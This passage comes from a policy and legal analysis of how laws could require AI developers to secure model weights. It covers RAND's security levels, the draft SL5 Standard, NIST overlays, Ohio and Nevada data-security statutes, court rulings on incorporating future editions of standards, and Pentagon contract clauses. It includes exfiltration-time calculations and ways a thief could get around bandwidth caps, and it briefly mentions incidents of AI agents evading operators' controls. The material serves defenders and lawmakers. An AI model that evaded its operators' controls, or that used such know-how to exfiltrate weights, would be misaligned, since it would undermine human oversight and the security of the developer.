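The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about details of SL3. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Either side in a lawsuit over SL4 could therefore find a respectable expert to support it.

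The benchmark measures are easier to check. An inspector can see whether the company keeps weights only on servers and whether sensitive access needs several people's approval. Other measures are comparisons, such as a security team with more capacity than at SL2, or require judgement, such as "substantial funding" for testing. Some experts insisted that a company could not secure its weights unless it reduced access to the low tens of people, while others considered that reduction unnecessary or impractical. A legislature could adopt the measures that most experts accept and set the disputed numbers itself, but it would then be writing its own standard, using RAND's report as a source.

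RAND has since applied its method to other problems, including how to protect the techniques behind AI progress. Its report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 routes and proposes a separate scale of five "insight security levels", so a law that referred only to "RAND Level 3" would now be ambiguous. The report describes its framework as "conditional rather than prescriptive".

### The SL5 Standard

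The SL5 Task Force started in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit organisation. Its first standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is version 0.1, a "preliminary draft". The aim is to let American AI companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, because a company cannot add them quickly in an emergency.

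The draft assumes a top-priority attack comparable to the work of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge. The attackers spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation, using a state's infrastructure and the access that state has built up over decades. The draft is intended mainly for companies close to automating their own AI research. Such a company may gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could accept a degree of isolation that would ruin an online service.

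Version 0.1 of the SL5 standard is an overlay on SP 800-53. For each of about 40 controls and enhancements, it reproduces NIST's text, then adds guidance or fills in some of the values NIST leaves blank. It includes two-person approval (AC-3(2)) and exfiltration prevention (SC-7(10)), both of which NIST's high baseline omits. A company that already follows SP 800-53 can see what the overlay would require it to add. The overlay is partial, so a company could meet all of it and still be well short of SL5. The drafters say SL5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, and they plan to map their requirements to the Pentagon's rules for cloud services that handle secret information.

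Its main requirements are these:

- **Isolated network.** The systems used to develop, train and run protected models have no connection to outside networks. Sites can link to each other through encrypted lines, each with two encryption devices in series from different manufacturers.
- **Weight enclaves.** Any system that handles the weights directly sits in a smaller, more isolated zone inside one building. Only code that the company has tested and signed may run there. Transfers too large for the enclave's outbound limit go by encrypted physical media.
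- **Facilities.** Buildings follow a suitable subset of the American intelligence agencies' construction rules for secure rooms. These rules cover soundproofing, alarms and radio shielding. Wireless devices are banned, and interlocking doors stop people from following an employee inside.
- **Chips.** AI accelerators must keep their memory closed to the computer that hosts them, refuse unsigned code and resist physical tampering.
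- **Staff.** Every job has one of five sensitivity levels. Only people cleared at the top level may enter the secure zones without an escort, and two authorised people must always be present.

Some of these requirements are unusually easy to measure. The racks in an enclave, for example, must weaken electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels across a stated range of frequencies, which an engineer can test with the right instruments. The company must also rescreen staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Other parts of the standard leave central decisions to the company, including which of its models pass the threshold for protection. A statute that adopted the standard without its own definition of a covered model would therefore let a developer exempt itself.

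The chip requirements may be the hardest to meet. Thiergart and colleagues note that the memory protection in NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators still depends on the host's processor, and that commercial products are not guaranteed to withstand physical attacks. Chipmakers have to design these protections in before manufacturing begins. An AI company cannot comply until its suppliers sell suitable chips, and the draft lists the availability of those chips as an open question.

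RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that companies would need more research before they could serve customers at that level. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design for serving customers at SL5, using hardware that lets data pass in only one direction and mathematically verified critical components. The operator would have limited connectivity and could not easily change the software.

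### How much a data cap would slow a thief

The most distinctive safeguard in the SL5 Standard is a bandwidth cap like the one in the previous section, but built into the hardware around an enclave. It relies on model weights being far larger than the text a model produces. Thiergart and colleagues want the cap to hold even if nobody notices an attempt to steal the weights.

The copying time is the size of the model divided by the speed of the line. A two-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits. The last column of the table assumes that the thief first rounds the weights to shrink the file to a quarter of its size, which usually makes the model somewhat worse. The rule that only signed code may run in an enclave should make this rounding harder.

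| Outbound cap | Time to copy two terabytes | Time if shrunk to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5.1 years | 1.3 years |

The SL5 Standard assumes an attacker who works for years, so only the lowest cap in the table would stop the attacker without help from monitoring. The middle caps give staff time to notice the traffic and respond. A cap of about 170 kilobits per second would stretch the copying to three years and still let out about 3,500 words of plain text per second. That may be enough for a few thousand researchers, but perhaps not for a company running very large numbers of AI agents.

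A popular public service could not work under such a cap. If 100 million users each received 1,000 words a day, the text alone would come to about 0.6 terabytes daily. A line with just that capacity could transmit the whole model in little more than three days. A thief who used the entire line would cut off the users and be caught, but one who hid the theft in 5% of the traffic would need about 67 days. Some of the experts RAND consulted called output limits extremely useful, and others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. These figures suggest that the limits' usefulness depends largely on whether the model serves the public.

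A thief could get around a cap. If a company keeps copies of the model in five enclaves, someone with access to all of them could take a different fifth from each and finish in a fifth of the time. A thief could also carry the model out on a two-terabyte drive that fits in a pocket, so the cap does little without the rules on buildings and staff.

The SL5 Standard gives no figure for its cap on outgoing bandwidth. It has companies set the limit according to the size of the model and their own view of the threat, and lists the right threshold as an open question. A statute that adopted the standard would therefore include its best-defined safeguard without a number. A legislature could set a minimum time for copying the weights out, such as three years, rather than a maximum speed. To check compliance, an auditor would need only the size of the stored weights and the combined capacity of the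 outgoing lines. The permitted speed would also rise with model size, so a model ten times larger could have a line ten times faster.

### Open questions and the people who drafted it

Of the doubts that Thiergart and colleagues list, the most important for lawmakers is whether a private company can vet its staff well enough. Applicants would fill in a form modelled on the one the American government uses for security clearances, but the company could check the answers only against sources that a private employer may lawfully use. Thiergart and colleagues consider this the closest that companies can come to government clearances, and say that it may still need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. A state could not supply most of these. If California or New York required SL5 vetting, federal agencies would still hold the records and powers needed to make it reliable.

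The draft lists as uncertain whether privacy laws in California and Illinois let companies monitor staff closely enough. Both states also have frontier AI laws, so either legislature could require monitoring in one statute that it restricts in another.

Another open question is whether a company should approve its own buildings. Its chief security officer or a site security manager certifies that a facility meets the rules, and the drafters ask whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government approval. An outside accreditor named in a statute would be an obvious remedy. It is also unclear whether encryption devices can protect long-distance links against a state. If they cannot, companies might be unable to train one model across several sites.

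Another provision could not work as a legal duty in its present form. It requires companies to screen all incoming data for content designed to corrupt or manipulate their models, but by the draft's own account the best available methods fail against sophisticated attackers. A company would either be in breach from the start or comply by running a tool known to be inadequate.

The contributors named in the draft include Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's top security officer. Others are Vijay Bolina, formerly of Google DeepMind, Phil Venables, formerly of Google Cloud, and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency. The drafters say that the list is unfinished and that being named does not mean agreeing with the whole text. By March 2026 the task force had about 100 people on its technical side,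 including staff from AI companies and data centre operators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also lists chip providers and government representatives among the participants.

This gives the draft practical knowledge that a legislature lacks, but it also means that employees of the companies a law would regulate helped write the requirements. Clinton, Bolina and Venables also appear in the acknowledgements of RAND's report, so agreement between the two documents is weaker evidence than it would be if they had no contributors in common. The draft invites comments by email but describes no vote, appeal or fixed period for objections, all of which a recognised standards body would normally have.

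### NIST's overlays and their timetable

NIST does have established procedures, but its AI overlays have moved slowly. On 14 August 2025 it released a concept paper and opened an online discussion group. The announcement, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, presented the project as a response to workshop discussions of AI security. NIST initially aimed to publish a draft for one type of system early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025.

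In January 2026 NIST instead issued the annotated outline mentioned in the previous section. It proposed an overview and four overlays, for predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and AI agents, in that order. Drafts of the overview and the first overlay were due by the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June 2026. NIST intended to finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources".

The drafts had not appeared by the start of December 2026. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed the concept paper and the January outline but no later draft. The page still lists a planned overlay for developers and includes model weights among the components the series will address.

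A frontier AI law would need the developer overlay. NIST says this overlay is meant to link the controls in SP 800-53 to existing guidance for AI developers. That guidance includes SP 800-218A, on writing secure software for generative AI, and a draft on preventing the misuse of powerful models. The draft mostly covers a different problem from theft, so weight security might be only part of what the overlay addresses.

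The outline for predictive AI shows what the finished documents may look like. For each control, it marks whether NIST would change the requirement, recommend a value for a blank in it, or only add explanation. Of the 11 controls in its sample table, only vulnerability scanning is marked for a recommended value. Preventing exfiltration is marked only for added explanation, and two-person approval is not among the controls under consideration. NIST warned that the list was incomplete, so these choices may change. If the developer overlay followed the same pattern, it would still leave companies or regulators to choose most of the values that determine how hard theft would be.

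The outline's assumption of a moderate rating would apply to every overlay in the series, although NIST has said it will revisit the assumption. If it stays, a developer could follow the overlay and still leave out controls that appear only in the high baseline. One of these is SC-7(21), which isolates parts of a system from each other. The SL5 Standard uses it to define its enclaves. A statute could avoid this by requiring the high baseline as well as the overlay.

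NIST has worked faster on other AI security topics. In July 2026 it released Guo and Tomlinson's analysis of AI data centres as the draft SP 800-239. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* reports that comments closed on 25 September and that NIST meant the document to lay the groundwork for later guidelines. The draft therefore offers analysis and recommendations, with little that a law could enforce. After a workshop in May, NIST and two other agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents evade their operators' controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The overlays may therefore be late more because of NIST's priorities and staffing than because of its procedures.

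### A statute that named the project

On 29 September 2026 President Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". On 20 October NIST renamed its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). NIST did not change documents it had already issued, so the January outline keeps the old name.

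If a state had passed a law in spring 2026 requiring developers to follow "the NIST Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, as NIST revises them from time to time", the law would by December have referred to a project that had been renamed and had not published any overlay. A court would probably accept that the renamed project was the same one, because NIST says so on the project page. The missing text would be harder to fix. A judge might hold that developers owed nothing until NIST published an overlay, or that the provision was too vague to enforce. Either way, the law would have given the state no rule on weight security.

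The new vocabulary would cause smaller problems. State laws define "artificial intelligence" but not "SI", so if NIST wrote an overlay for "SI developers", a company might argue that its product was not a super intelligence. ExecutiveGov reports that the order covers official communications and documents other than statutes, which suggests that the new wording does not change anyone's legal duties. A state would still do better to say in its own law that the duties are unchanged.

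Citing a publication number instead of a title would help only partly, because the number can change too. The January outline planned the developer overlay as NISTIR 8605C, and its method relies on a list of attacks on machine learning published as NIST AI 100-2. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) issued a draft with the same title as that list but a new number, SP 2400-102. The draft added attacks on AI agents, and NIST invited comments until 18 December. A drafter can deal with both changes by writing "or any document that NIST identifies as its successor" and by making the duty start a fixed time after NIST publishes a final version.

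The renaming also shows that the President ultimately controls federal documents. NIST experts write the text, but they work under him, and he changed the name with one order and had ordered additions to SP 800-53 with another in 2025. A state that adopts NIST's overlays as NIST revises them therefore gives the White House some influence over its own law. A new name does little harm, but this influence would matter more if an administration wanted weaker or stronger security requirements for AI companies than the state had chosen.

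### What a law could cite in December 2026

| Document | Status | Who can change it | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's security levels | Finished research report, with benchmarks that its authors expect to correct | RAND | Whether most listed measures are in place, but not whether the attacker would fail |
| SL5 Standard (Thiergart and colleagues) | Version 0.1, partial | The SL5 Task Force | Buildings, encryption devices, signed code and vetting dates, but not the data cap |
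| NIST's overlay for AI developers | Planned, with no draft | NIST, under federal direction | Nothing yet |
| SP 800-239 | First public draft | NIST, under federal direction | Whether a developer follows voluntary recommendations |

The published documents are free to read, but RAND keeps the copyright in its report and asks readers to link to its website instead of posting copies elsewhere. A state that wanted to print the benchmarks in an official publication would first need RAND's agreement.

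RAND's security levels are the most widely used of these standards. Google DeepMind's framework and the EU code both refer to them, so companies and regulators already share the vocabulary. The levels are most useful for specifying which attacker to defend against. The SL5 Standard is closer to what an auditor needs because it uses SP 800-53's numbering, so an assessor who knows that catalogue could follow it. But it covers only the highest level. There is no comparable overlay for SL3, the level for models that need protection against criminals, where experts agree more and testing is affordable. An SL3 overlay would probably help legislators more than a second version of the SL5 Standard.

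### Citing a draft now or waiting

The main reason to cite a draft now is that construction takes a long time. Thiergart and colleagues argue that companies have to plan secure buildings and influence chip designs years before they need them. If legislators wait for a final text in 2028, a company that has just built an ordinary data centre will have to replace it or ask for an exemption. An early reference in law would give managers a reason to spend money on protection that customers do not see. The final version may also be delayed indefinitely, as NIST's timetable and the late European standards show.

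The case for waiting is that draft version 0.1 requires chips that may not be on sale, screening that does not yet work and a cap with no number set. If a law fixed that version, its errors would stay binding even after the task force had corrected them. If a law followed the task force's revisions, a small non-profit could change the legal duties of the largest AI companies by posting a new file. The non-profit might also close one day, leaving the law tied to a document that nobody maintained. Legal force could also harm the drafting. Security staff from AI companies took part in a voluntary project that aimed to keep SL5 possible. If their answers could lead to fines for their employers, company lawyers would probably want to review them first.

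These objections are strong against a mandate but much weaker against a duty to disclose. A law could say: "A developer shall publish how its protection of model weights compares with each requirement of the SL5 Standard, version 0.1, and explain any difference." A developer that found a requirement impractical could say so without being fined. The public would learn which companies have begun to prepare, though the law would have to allow redactions, as the state laws do. The disclosures would also give the task force the evidence about feasibility it has asked for.

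A legislature can base a binding rule on the settled part of the drafts. Two-person approval and the prevention of exfiltration are existing NIST controls, with stable text and a release number to cite, but they leave blanks that the legislature would have to fill in. A statute could require two people to approve every copy of the weights, and require developers to limit outgoing bandwidth so that copying the model would take at least three years. The three-year period would be the legislature's own guess, and too strict for a model served to the public, so the law should let a regulator change it by rule.

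## Ohio and Nevada data-security laws that name outside standards

Ohio and Nevada have laws that protect personal data by naming security documents that other organisations write and revise. Ohio gives a legal defence to companies that voluntarily follow a named document, whereas Nevada requires merchants to follow one. Both laws refer to the current version of the documents, which publishers have revised several times since the laws took effect. The frontier AI laws avoid referring to changing documents by naming none. Neither state's law covers model weights.

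### Ohio's defence

Ohio's Data Protection Act took effect on 2 November 2018, according to the Ohio Revised Code's *Safe harbor requirements* (2018). It helps a business whose customers sue after a data breach. If they bring a tort claim (a claim for a civil wrong such as negligence) and blame the breach on poor security, the business can defeat the claim by proving that it had a written cybersecurity programme, complied with it, and kept it in reasonable conformity with a recognised framework. The list is in the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*:

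- NIST's Cybersecurity Framework
- NIST SP 800-171
- NIST SP 800-53 and SP 800-53A, which explains how to assess the controls
- FedRAMP's security assessment framework
- the Critical Security Controls of the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit organisation
- the ISO/IEC 27000 family.

A business can choose one document or combine several. If it relies on the payment card industry's standard, it must also conform to a framework on the list. Companies already under certain federal security laws, such as the one on health records, can rely on those laws instead, but must conform to them in full.

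The programme must suit the size and activities of the business, the sensitivity of the data, the cost of security tools and the resources available, so a dentist can do less than a bank. It must also be designed to protect against "any anticipated threats", so a company that certified a small part of its business under ISO/IEC 27001 but not its main customer database would have trouble proving the defence.

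TrustedSec's *Is Ohio Senate Bill 220 an Example for the Other 49 States*, a security company's blog post, quotes the Act's declaration that it creates no minimum standard and no liability for businesses that ignore it. California's attorney general took the opposite approach in 2016, treating a failure to implement every applicable CIS control as a lack of reasonable security. Locke Lord (2018), a law firm, calls this a "reverse safe harbor". Under California's approach, even a company that implements every control is not guaranteed to win a case.

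### Nevada's mandate

Nevada passed its law in 2009. InfoLawGroup's *Nevada Law Incorporates PCI and Provides a Liability Safe Harbor* (2009) describes it as apparently the second state law to adopt the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), after a Minnesota law that adopted only part of one subsection. The standard comes from the PCI Security Standards Council, a private body founded by the major card companies.

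The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Security and Privacy of Personal Information* requires businesses in Nevada that accept payment cards to comply with the current version of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard by the date the PCI Security Standards Council sets. A business that complies is not liable for damages after a breach unless its gross negligence or intentional misconduct caused the breach. A violation is a deceptive trade practice, and the attorney general or a district attorney can seek an injunction. The law also names the council's "successor organization", so the duty would survive if another body took over the standard.

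Nevada's own government agencies have a looser duty to follow the current CIS controls or corresponding NIST standards "to the extent practicable". A state office must publish a list of federal requirements that also satisfy those controls, so each agency doesn't have to work out the overlap itself.

### What happened when the standards changed

The Ohio Act gives a business one year from the publication date stated in a revised framework to conform to it. Nevada gives merchants until the deadline set by the PCI Security Standards Council. The council published PCI DSS 4.0 in March 2022, retired the previous version, 3.2.1, on 31 March 2024, and made many of the new requirements optional until 31 March 2025. The table compares Ohio's deadline with the publisher's for five revisions.

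| Revision | Date of publication | Ohio's deadline | Publisher's deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53, Revision 5 | September 2020 | September 2021 | None for private companies |
| PCI DSS 4.0 | March 2022 | March 2023 | 31 March 2024, or 31 March 2025 for many new requirements |
| ISO/IEC 27001, third edition | October 2022 | October 2023 | 31 October 2025 for certified companies |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | February 2024 | February 2025 | None |
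| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | June 2024 | June 2025 | 31 December 2024 |

If thieves had stolen card numbers in June 2023 from two online shops, one in Ohio and one in Nevada, that both still used PCI DSS version 3.2.1, the Nevada shop would have complied with state law because the council still accepted that version. The Ohio shop could not have relied on its compliance with version 3.2.1, because its year to adopt the newer version had ended in March. An Ohio company with a valid certificate under the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 had a similar problem for two years. By contrast, Ohio allowed about six months more than the council for the move to PCI DSS 4.0.1.

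Ohio has a separate rule for a business that uses several frameworks. If two or more of them change, it must conform to all the revisions within a year of the latest publication date. A retailer using PCI DSS and ISO/IEC 27001 would have had until October 2023 to adopt both new editions. A company using frameworks that change often might argue that each revision extends the deadline for the others. If NIST kept to its plan of up to two minor releases of SP 800-53 a year, and courts counted those as revisions, the deadline might keep moving back indefinitely.

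The Act doesn't specify whether a minor release counts as a revision. If it does, businesses relying on SP 800-53 had until 27 August 2026 to conform to Release 5.2.0. Since 2018, NIST has also moved the control baselines to SP 800-53B, as part of Revision 5, but Ohio's list omits that document. In version 2.0, NIST shortened the title of the Cybersecurity Framework, which the list still calls the "Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity". A judge would probably overlook both changes, but a company that needs the defence bears the risk that one won't.

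Nevada avoids most of these problems by adopting the council's dates, but this lets a private body set a legal deadline. Soon after the law passed, InfoLawGroup's *Nevada's Security of Personal Information Law Post Four* (2009) called the standard's constant revision one of the biggest problems with the mandate. However, merchants' contracts with banks and card companies already required them to keep up with the revisions.

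### The constitutional objection to future editions

State constitutions give the power to make laws to the legislature, and many state courts have held that a legislature cannot adopt rules that another body has yet to write. Legislators can read a standard's existing edition before they vote, but not later ones. Federal courts have a related doctrine on delegating power to private bodies.

Kansas prosecuted theatre operators for breaking a law that required electrical wiring to follow the National Electrical Code, which private associations revised every two years. The Supreme Court of Kansas, in *State v. Crawford* (1919), held the clause void. It observed that owners might pay to meet the code and then have to start again when the associations revised it. Property owners also had no practical way to find out what the code required, and could not petition its drafters as they could petition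 legislators. The court told the legislature to put any rule it wanted into a bill and pass it.

In *State Ex Rel. Kirschner v. Urquhart* (1957), Washington's Supreme Court explained that the Kansas law would have raised no question if it had named the 1915 edition or any other existing edition. The case concerned the legislature's reliance on a list of accredited foreign medical colleges that private societies did not draw up until three years later.

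Courts have applied the same reasoning to documents from public bodies. *The Myth of the State Nondelegation Doctrines* (Postell and May, 2022) describes a 1978 Arizona decision against a welfare law that defined fraud by reference to federal and state rules that could change later. In 1995, Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a law that tied local wage rates to those of the US Department of Labor. Using a federal publisher such as NIST therefore doesn't remove the problem, although many states scrutinise private publishers more strictly.

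Two cases about a medical manual are the closest parallels to a modern security standard. New Mexico and Pennsylvania both required doctors to rate injured workers' disabilities under the latest edition of the American Medical Association's guides. New Mexico's Supreme Court upheld its state's requirement in *Madrid v. St. Joseph Hospital* (1996). Pennsylvania's Supreme Court struck down that state's version in *Protz* (2017), and the legislature named a particular edition the next year in response. Courts that let a law refer to the latest edition of an outside document often stress that the publisher writes for its own professional purposes and has no interest in the particular dispute.

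Other decisions support moving references. Postell and May found that courts in most states uphold licensing laws that depend on private accreditation, although a Kansas court rejected one for pharmacists. They cite data showing that constitutional challenges to all kinds of delegation have succeeded less often since 1980. A lawyer who relied only on the older cases would therefore overstate the risk of a successful challenge.

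### Courts that freeze the reference

A court can avoid the constitutional question of delegation by reading a law's reference to an outside standard as the edition in force when the legislature adopted the law. A Missouri county's ordinance relied on "the most current edition" of a rabies guide from a private veterinary association. In 1992 a Missouri court read this as the edition in force when the county passed the ordinance, because including later editions would be an unlawful delegation. The South Carolina Attorney General (1999) discussed the case in an informal opinion on a bill that would have adopted new editions of building codes automatically a year after publication. The Attorney General advised against the bill because neither the legislature nor an agency could accept future editions without considering them.

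Ohio's one-year rule resembles the one in the South Carolina bill, but it affects a defence, while the bill would have imposed duties. A customer who lost a lawsuit because of a revised framework could still object that a private publisher had helped decide the outcome.

The Missouri solution would work badly in Nevada. A court that read "current version" as the version in force when the law passed would hold merchants to an edition from about 2009, which card companies no longer accept. The Nevada law also refers to a successor organisation and to the council's compliance dates, so it is hard to argue that legislators meant a single edition. A Nevada court would probably have to uphold the reference to future editions or strike it down.

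Legal scholars also dispute the habit of freezing references. Hartnett (2025) argues that it no longer makes sense, at least for references to federal statutes and the federal rules of court procedure. Dorf's *Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law* defends moving references on practical grounds, including that they can solve collective action problems. If ten states followed the current edition of SP 800-53, a developer would face one set of controls instead of ten editions adopted in different years. Dorf concedes that moving references have a democratic drawback, which may be greater when a private council publishes the standard, since its members don't answer to any voters. The article therefore supports a reference to NIST better than one to ISO or the SL5 Task Force.

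### California, New York and Illinois

California courts have objected to laws that adopt future versions of outside rules. In *Brock v. Superior Court* (1937), the state Supreme Court accepted that a law could adopt existing federal rules but said that adopting future ones was generally unconstitutional. In 1975, a court relied partly on this objection when it overturned a conviction for exceeding a tuna catch limit. California Corporate & Securities Law's *Why Incorporation May Be Unconstitutional* (2013), a lawyer's blog post, quotes both decisions and notes that the legislature has nevertheless continued to adopt future changes to federal law in its corporations statutes.

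In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), California's Supreme Court took a more permissive view, allowing the city of Alhambra to consider an ordinance that tied its firefighters' pay to pay in Los Angeles. The legislature still had to settle the basic policy and provide a safeguard against abuse. The safeguard was that Los Angeles had to pay its own firefighters, so it had no reason to set excessive wages. Federal agencies must follow SP 800-53, which gives NIST a similar reason to keep it workable. The card companies, by contrast, mostly write rules that merchants pay to follow.

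In *International Assn. of Plumbing etc. Officials v. California Building Stds. Com* (1997), a private publisher wanted the state to adopt its mechanical code. The California Court of Appeal refused because the publisher's reading of the law would have given a private organisation a veto over state regulation. A California law on securing model weights would be safest if it named a dated edition of a standard and had an agency decide on each replacement.

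In *Darweger v. Staats* (1935), New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, struck down a state law that gave legal force to industry codes approved under a federal recovery programme, because the President could later modify those codes. Adopting standards as of a fixed date doesn't avoid every problem in New York. When the labour commissioner adopted federal workplace standards as they stood on 27 December 1980, public employers objected that the rule only referred to the standards, although the state constitution requires agencies to file their rules. The court affirmed a decision in the employers' favour in *Matter of New York State Coalition of Pub. Employers* (1983). With some exceptions, the constitution also forbids an Act to adopt an existing law without printing it. A NIST publication is not a law, so that ban may not apply, but a cautious drafter would let a regulator choose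 the edition and make sure that the regulator files the text.

Illinois does not appear to have a leading court decision on future editions of private standards, but its statutes are clearer. The Illinois Administrative Code's *General Provisions* require an agency that adopts an outside standard to give its date and exclude later editions, and the Illinois Statutes require the publisher to make copies readily available to the public. When one Act cites another, however, the Illinois Compiled Statutes take the citation to include later amendments. That rule covers only laws, so it would not settle whether an undated reference to ISO/IEC 27001 included later editions. The Illinois liability bill that relies on European security requirements has the same gap, and the publisher in that case is a foreign regulator.

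The objection largely does not apply to California's frontier AI law, because a developer that promises to follow SP 800-53 as NIST revises it has itself chosen to be bound by future editions.

### Little evidence of effects

Little is known about whether the Ohio Act has improved security. A legal research site's copy of the Ohio Revised Code (2018) lists two related cases from 2025, *Giddings v. CBIZ Benefits & Insurance Services* in federal court and *Gales v. Ohio Lottery Commission* in the Ohio Court of Claims, but the listing does not establish that the defence succeeded in either. The defence depends on facts about a company's security, so a court would usually consider it only after the parties had exchanged evidence, and many data-breach lawsuits settle or fail before then.

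Ohio's defence also applies only to tort claims, so customers can still sue for breach of contract, and it may not help an Ohio company sued in another state under that state's law. A study of its effect would have to compare Ohio businesses with similar ones elsewhere and account for undiscovered breaches. A study of Nevada's law would have to separate its effect from that of merchants' contracts. The state has at least told businesses about the duty, through a checklist from the Nevada Attorney General (2017) that includes compliance with the current version of PCI DSS.

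Other legislatures copied the idea without waiting for proof that it worked. Utah created a similar defence in 2021, but withholds it from a company that had actual notice of a threat and failed to act on it in a reasonable time. The same year, Connecticut barred punitive damages against companies that conform to a recognised framework. Iowa created a defence in 2023.

Similar defences now appear in AI legislation, including a Texas law. Fryc lists bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that would protect developers from product liability claims if they tested and audited their systems in line with industry best practice. Developers would also have to send the attorney general a data sheet on intended uses, training data, foreseeable risks and test results. Ohio's law names the standards that qualify, but under these bills people injured by an AI product could lose a claim because the developer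 had followed practices that nobody had put in a single document.

### Using these laws as models for weight security

The provisions on time are the easiest to reuse. A weight-security law could combine Ohio's fixed grace period with Nevada's deference to the publisher by setting the deadline at one year or the publisher's date, whichever is later. It should also state whether minor releases count as revisions and, like Nevada's law, provide for a successor to the publisher. Utah's exception would suit a law covering AI developers particularly well, because intelligence agencies sometimes warn companies about a specific attacker. A developer that ignored such a warning would lose its protection even if it had followed every control.

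Ohio's incentive, a defence against data-breach lawsuits, would be much weaker for model weights. When personal data is stolen, state laws require companies to notify the people it belongs to, who can then sue. A stolen model may contain nobody's records. The people it eventually harms may have no connection to the developer, and they would have to prove that the attacker used the stolen copy. Lawsuits over stolen weights are therefore unlikely, so a defence against them is worth little to a developer. If victims of a disaster did sue, the defence could leave them without compensation because the developer had conformed to a general framework.

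Ohio's long list of standards makes sense for businesses of every size, most of which face criminals looking for easy targets. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and they are rich enough to meet one demanding standard. If they could choose from Ohio's list, they would probably pick the standard that left them the most discretion. Requiring "reasonable" conformity also lets a judge consider the cost, and the measures needed against a nation-state attacker may look excessive for any private business.

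Nevada's mandate fits better because it doesn't depend on lawsuits, but it relies on an enforcement system that the state did not have to build. Card companies suffer from fraud, so they have a reason to want strict rules. They can act through the banks to demand assessments, impose charges and stop a merchant from taking cards. No comparable group can cut off an AI developer that guards its weights badly. The companies that help write the SL5 Standard would have to pay to meet it, so they have a reason to keep it affordable but not to make it strict. A state that copied Nevada's wording would need its own inspectors and a public official who could reject a weakened edition.

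## Pentagon contracts and the withdrawn export rule on model weights

The Pentagon has used a moving reference on a much larger scale than Nevada, pointing to a NIST document in contracts with its suppliers. When NIST was about to publish a new revision in 2024, the Pentagon stopped the reference from updating to it. In December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to extend its contract security rules to AI, including model weights. The Commerce Department had earlier tried to protect weights with a rule on export licences, but withdrew it before companies had to comply.

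### The contract clause and SP 800-171

Military contractors hold a lot of sensitive but unclassified information, such as engineering drawings. The government calls it controlled unclassified information, and NIST SP 800-171 sets out how private organisations should protect it. NIST derived the document from the moderate baseline of SP 800-53 and kept mainly the controls that protect confidentiality. Revision 2, from 2020, has 110 requirements, which assessors check in smaller parts. The first requirement limits access to authorised users, programs and devices, and has six parts, such as whether the company has identified its authorised devices.

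The Pentagon imposes these requirements through a standard contract clause, *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024). A contractor must meet the version of SP 800-171 "in effect at the time the solicitation is issued", unless the contracting officer authorises another. A solicitation is the Pentagon's invitation to bid. Because the clause gives no revision number, a new NIST revision changes the terms of every later contract without any action by the Pentagon. It doesn't affect contracts already signed.

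A company could therefore have to meet two revisions at once if it used the same network for one contract from a solicitation issued before a new revision and another from a solicitation issued after it. In practice, a company that bids regularly would have to move to the new revision almost immediately.

Under the companion provision in the eCFR, a company that bids represents that it will implement the version in effect. This weakens the constitutional objection to future editions, because the company agrees to a particular version when it bids, a choice the Kansas theatre owners did not have. The representation also gives the government a legal claim against a company that bids without intending to comply.

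Unlike the fixed-edition draft in the first section, the clause allows equivalent safeguards. A contractor can ask in writing to vary from a requirement, and the Pentagon's chief information officer decides whether the requirement is inapplicable or the contractor's alternative is equally effective. The contractor can present that decision again under later contracts.

Contractors must report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it and keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days so that the Pentagon can investigate. The clause counts any compromise of information as an incident, including cases in which someone may have copied information to unauthorised media. In California, New York and Illinois, by contrast, the theft of model weights is reportable only if it leads to death or injury.

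The duties extend to subcontractors that handle the same information, and any outside cloud provider must offer security equivalent to FedRAMP's moderate baseline. An AI developer that rented its computing power would need a similar provision, since an attacker could target the cloud provider instead of the developer.

The clause would still protect few frontier models. It covers controlled information that the Pentagon supplies or that a contractor collects, develops or uses in performing the contract. A general-purpose model that a company trained with its own money before the contract would usually fall outside that definition, even if the Pentagon bought access to it. Weights that a contractor had adjusted using controlled technical data might fall inside. The clause could therefore require a company to protect the Pentagon's drawings but let it decide how to secure its most valuable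 model.

### The Pentagon holds its contractors to Revision 2

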